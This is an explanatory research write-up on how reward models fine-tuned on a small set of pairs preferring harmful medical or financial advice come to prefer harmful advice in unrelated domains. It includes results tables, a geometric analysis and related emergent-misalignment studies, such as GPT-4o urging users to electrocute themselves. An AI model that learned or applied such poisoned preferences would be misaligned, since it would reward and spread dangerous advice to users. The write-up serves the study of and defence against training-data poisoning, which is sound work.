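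Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which better show how often ordinary rewording matters. The same Qwen3-based reward model ranked the four responses identically for all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that was asked to write out a ranking, was almost as accurate on pairs (69.8%) but gave identical rankings in only 16% of cases.

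## When training on one harmful domain reverses a reward model's judgement in others

If annotators mark harmful medical advice as the better response, the rules "prefer harmful medical advice" and "prefer harmful advice" fit their labels equally well. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested which rule a reward model learns from such labels. Their reward models came to prefer harmful advice in domains the new training data never mentioned.

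Researchers had already observed a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in models that write text. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as telling users to electrocute themselves.

### The training pairs and the control

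Puri and Prakash started from two public reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had trained the series on 26 million preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Puri and Prakash then fine-tuned the models for 63 steps on only 1,000 pairs from a single domain, medical or financial. Each pair had a sound answer and a harmful one, with the harmful one marked as preferred.

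In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The sound answer is that a doctor should see her that day, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. Both answers are calm, fluent and similar in length. Half the harmful answers recommend something dangerous and half discourage something necessary, so a model can't fit the labels by always preferring action or always preferring caution. Users state no plan or belief in their questions, so the model can't fit the labels by preferring answers that agree with the user either.

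DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 799 test pairs, about 100 in each of eight domains. If one model had written both sets, its harmful answers might have shared some habit of phrasing, and a reward model could have done well on the test by detecting it. Using two different models makes this unlikely, but their instructions were constructed similarly, so both sets could still share a tone that such instructions produce in any language model.

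A control model had the same fine-tuning on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as preferred. It didn't come to prefer harmful advice, so the fine-tuning procedure and the medical subject alone don't explain the reversal. But reversing any strong preference, even one unrelated to harm, might have the same effect. The control doesn't test this, because the original model had a very strong preference for sound advice but almost none about politeness.

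### How far the reversal spreads

Before the fine-tuning, the Llama-based model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 test pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which it scored the harmful answer higher afterwards.

| Test domain | Politeness control | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 9 | 86 | 98 |
| Financial | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Home safety | 11 | 100 | 100 |
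| Legal | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Medical | 22 | 99 | 97 |
| Relationships | 2 | 55 | 90 |
| Sports | 10 | 95 | 98 |
| Technology and security | 6 | 86 | 98 |
| All | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |

An appendix to the paper gives the overall financial figure as 95.5%, but the rows for the eight domains are the same there and average 97.6%.

The Qwen-based model gave similar results, at 91.5% after medical training, 95.7% after financial training and 7.3% for the control. These experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When Puri and Prakash instead updated all the weights of the Llama-based model, the figures were 92.6% after medical training and 19.4% for the control. The control's errors may come from its training pairs, in which the politer answers were also longer, more hedged and less specific. The harmful answers in the test contain more hedges than the sound ones.

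Medical training reversed the ranking in every home safety pair but in only 55% of the relationship pairs. This may be because the original preferences differed in strength. The sound answer's average lead had been largest for relationships, at 44 points, and smallest for home safety, at 31.

Puri and Prakash also wrote 800 pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions from the first study of emergent misalignment. The Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in only 17% of these pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. These rates were lower than in the advice domains, even though the sound answers had started with a smaller average lead, so the original lead doesn't explain the difference. The rates were 69% and 90% on a question about a husband, but 0% and 3% on one about historical figures.

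Experiments suggest that language models fine-tuned on harmful data give more harmful answers when a prompt resembles that data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is for groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer in each model, so distance predicts the answer to any single prompt less well. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. These models gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the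 training data.

The reversal barely shows up on a standard benchmark. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's score fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after medical training and 79.0% after financial training, still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that consists mostly of picking the best of four responses. Its safety part covers when to refuse a harmful request and when to comply, which is a different skill from spotting bad advice in reply to an ordinary question. Accuracy on that part fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after medical training, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model therefore learned a rule that was broader than medical advice but narrower than harm in general.

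Puri and Prakash trained the underlying language models on the same pairs and concluded that reward models are easier to reverse. With direct preference optimisation, the method behind implicit reward models, Llama's preference for the harmful answer rose from 24.8% to 66.8% after medical training and 71.2% after financial training. Qwen's rose from 22.5% to about 30% in both cases. But they ranked answers by average log-probability per token, not by the implicit reward. That measure also depends on how ordinary an answer's wording is, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

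### Compression and rotation at the scored token

These reward models compute the score from the representation h of the last token, which Puri and Prakash call the scored token. With w as the weight vector of the reward head and α as the angle between w and h, the score is

r = |w| |h| cos α

The score is positive when the angle α between w and h is below 90° and negative when it is above 90°. In the Llama-based model, |w| stayed at about 0.99, and |h| averaged about 145 for both sound and harmful answers. The score is therefore roughly 144·cos α, and the answer with the smaller angle gets the higher score.

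Fine-tuning compressed these vectors, shrinking the angle between the representations of the sound answer and the harmful answer from 27.6° to 3.5° after medical training and to 4.0° after financial training and in the control. It also rotated them relative to the reward head, as the table shows. The scores follow from the formula and the average lengths and cosines in the paper.

| Llama-based model | α, sound | α, harmful | Score, sound | Score, harmful |
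|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Medical training | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Financial training | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

Compression limits how far apart the two scores can be. For two vectors of equal length separated by an angle θ, the scores can differ by at most 144 · 2 sin(θ/2), which is about 69 at 27.6° and 10 at 4°. This limit is the same whichever answer scores higher, so compression doesn't determine which one wins. In the control, the sound answer still led on average, though its lead fell from 37 points to 3.

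The ranking reverses only when the harmful answers end up closer to the reward head than the sound ones. The harmful answers were closer by about 1.0° after medical training and 1.4° after financial training. A turn of one or two degrees would not have changed the original ranking, where the sound answers were closer by 14.9°, but it was enough to reverse the ranking after compression.

Puri and Prakash describe the rotation as specific to harmful training, but in their measurements the harmful answers also turned towards the head in the control, from 92.8° to 91.1°. They ended up closer to the head than the sound answers only after harmful training. The sound answers moved the most in all three models, turning about 12° away from the head.

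After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference between the two angles had shrunk by 70%, but the model still preferred the sound answer in more than 90% of pairs. This timing alone is weak evidence for two separate changes, because a difference that goes from 15° to −1° has to pass through small positive values whatever the cause. The control is better evidence because its training ended with a small positive difference.

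The compression might also come from the reward-centring term in the training loss, which was meant to keep scores near zero on average. In its usual form, with the coefficient of 0.01 used here, this term adds 0.01 times the square of the sum of the two scores. Both answers in a control pair are sound, and if each started at about 30, like the sound answers in the test, the term would add 36 to the loss, compared with a Bradley–Terry loss of only 0.69 for a tie. Such a penalty would by itself push the scores of sound answers towards zero. A training run without the term would show how much of the compression remains.

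### Why training favours the general solution

Work on language models offers an explanation for why the reversal spreads. Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on different narrow datasets changes a model's activations along similar directions. Li and colleagues found that this holds for some datasets but not others. In the language model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction from its own training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

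The finding that advice datasets share a direction is the one relevant to these reward models, and two other studies support it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, by how strongly each pushed the activations in the misaligned direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Restoring the original output of the top five reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for the medical model, 51% to 13% for the financial one and 42% to 11% for the sports one. The test used only nine prompts. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, report that probes for harmful behaviour transfer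 between models fine-tuned on different domains.

A shared direction makes the general solution possible, but training could still produce the narrow one. According to later work by Soligo and colleagues, which Puri and Prakash summarise, the general solution reaches a lower loss for the same parameter norm (the overall size of the change to the weights) and is less sensitive to small disturbances.

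This can happen in a simple linear example. Suppose harmful and sound medical answers differ by c + m, where c is common to all harmful advice, m is specific to medicine, and the two are orthogonal. Let |c|² = 4 and |m|² = 1, and let the scores start tied. Training can add a vector of length 1 to the reward head.

- The narrow solution adds a vector along m, which leaves all other domains unchanged. The harmful medical answer then leads by 1, and the loss is 0.31.
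- The general solution adds a vector along c + m. The harmful medical answer leads by √5, or about 2.24, and the loss is 0.10.

The general solution also gives a harmful financial answer a lead of 4/√5, or about 1.79, although training included no financial pairs. The narrow solution does not use the longer of the two components, so it needs a larger change to fit the same labels. In the experiments, training turned the reward head by less than half a degree and changed the network's representations instead, so the example illustrates the argument but does not model those results.

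A model trained on one harmful domain can learn a narrow rule instead of a general one. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful medical advice, after which 19.8% of its answers to general questions and 51.7% of its answers to medical questions were misaligned. They then repeated the training with 5% more data, made up of harmless general examples that misaligned models had predicted poorly. The rate fell to 1.5% on general questions but stayed about the same on medical ones, at 52.4%. The model could therefore learn the narrow rule once the data included examples that the general rule fitted badly. Penalizing departures from the original model's predictions was less selective, lowering the rate to 1.6% on general questions and 35.8% on medical ones.

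Without such additions, the narrow solution is hard to find. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. No schedule produced much less general misalignment while fitting the training data equally well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can also cause general misalignment, even though it gives the model only a single number per answer. The paper suggests that such misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

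Domingues and colleagues list two alternatives to this explanation. Fine-tuning may strengthen a misaligned persona that the model acquired earlier, or the model may respond to the intent that the data imply. They point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, datasets and training set-ups, so the existing results can't be used to choose between them.

### Open questions for reward models

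This evidence about shared directions and more efficient solutions all comes from language models. Puri and Prakash show that medical and financial training have similar effects on a reward model's rankings, but not that they shift its representations in the same direction. One could test this by comparing the two directions, then removing the medical direction from the financially trained model's representations to see whether its original rankings return.

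The existing experiments also did not compare the loss and parameter norm of a general and a narrow solution. The result from Kaczér and colleagues suggests an experiment that mixes some correctly labelled pairs from other domains into the reversed medical pairs. If a few such pairs confined the reversal to medicine, that would show that reward models can also learn the narrow rule. This setup would resemble practice, because a real preference dataset with some harmful labels usually contains many correct ones. The existing experiments marked the harmful answer as preferred in every pair, and nearly every result comes from a single run with 1,000 pairs.

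It is also unknown whether a reversal requires compression. Puri and Prakash propose fine-tuning with a penalty that preserves the original gaps between scores. Both of their reward models come from the same developer, so others may behave differently.

The most important gap is that Puri and Prakash did not train a language model with a reversed reward model. They cite a 2026 study in which rewards from a prompted language model made open models misaligned after a short warm-up phase, so a reversed reward model could plausibly do the same.
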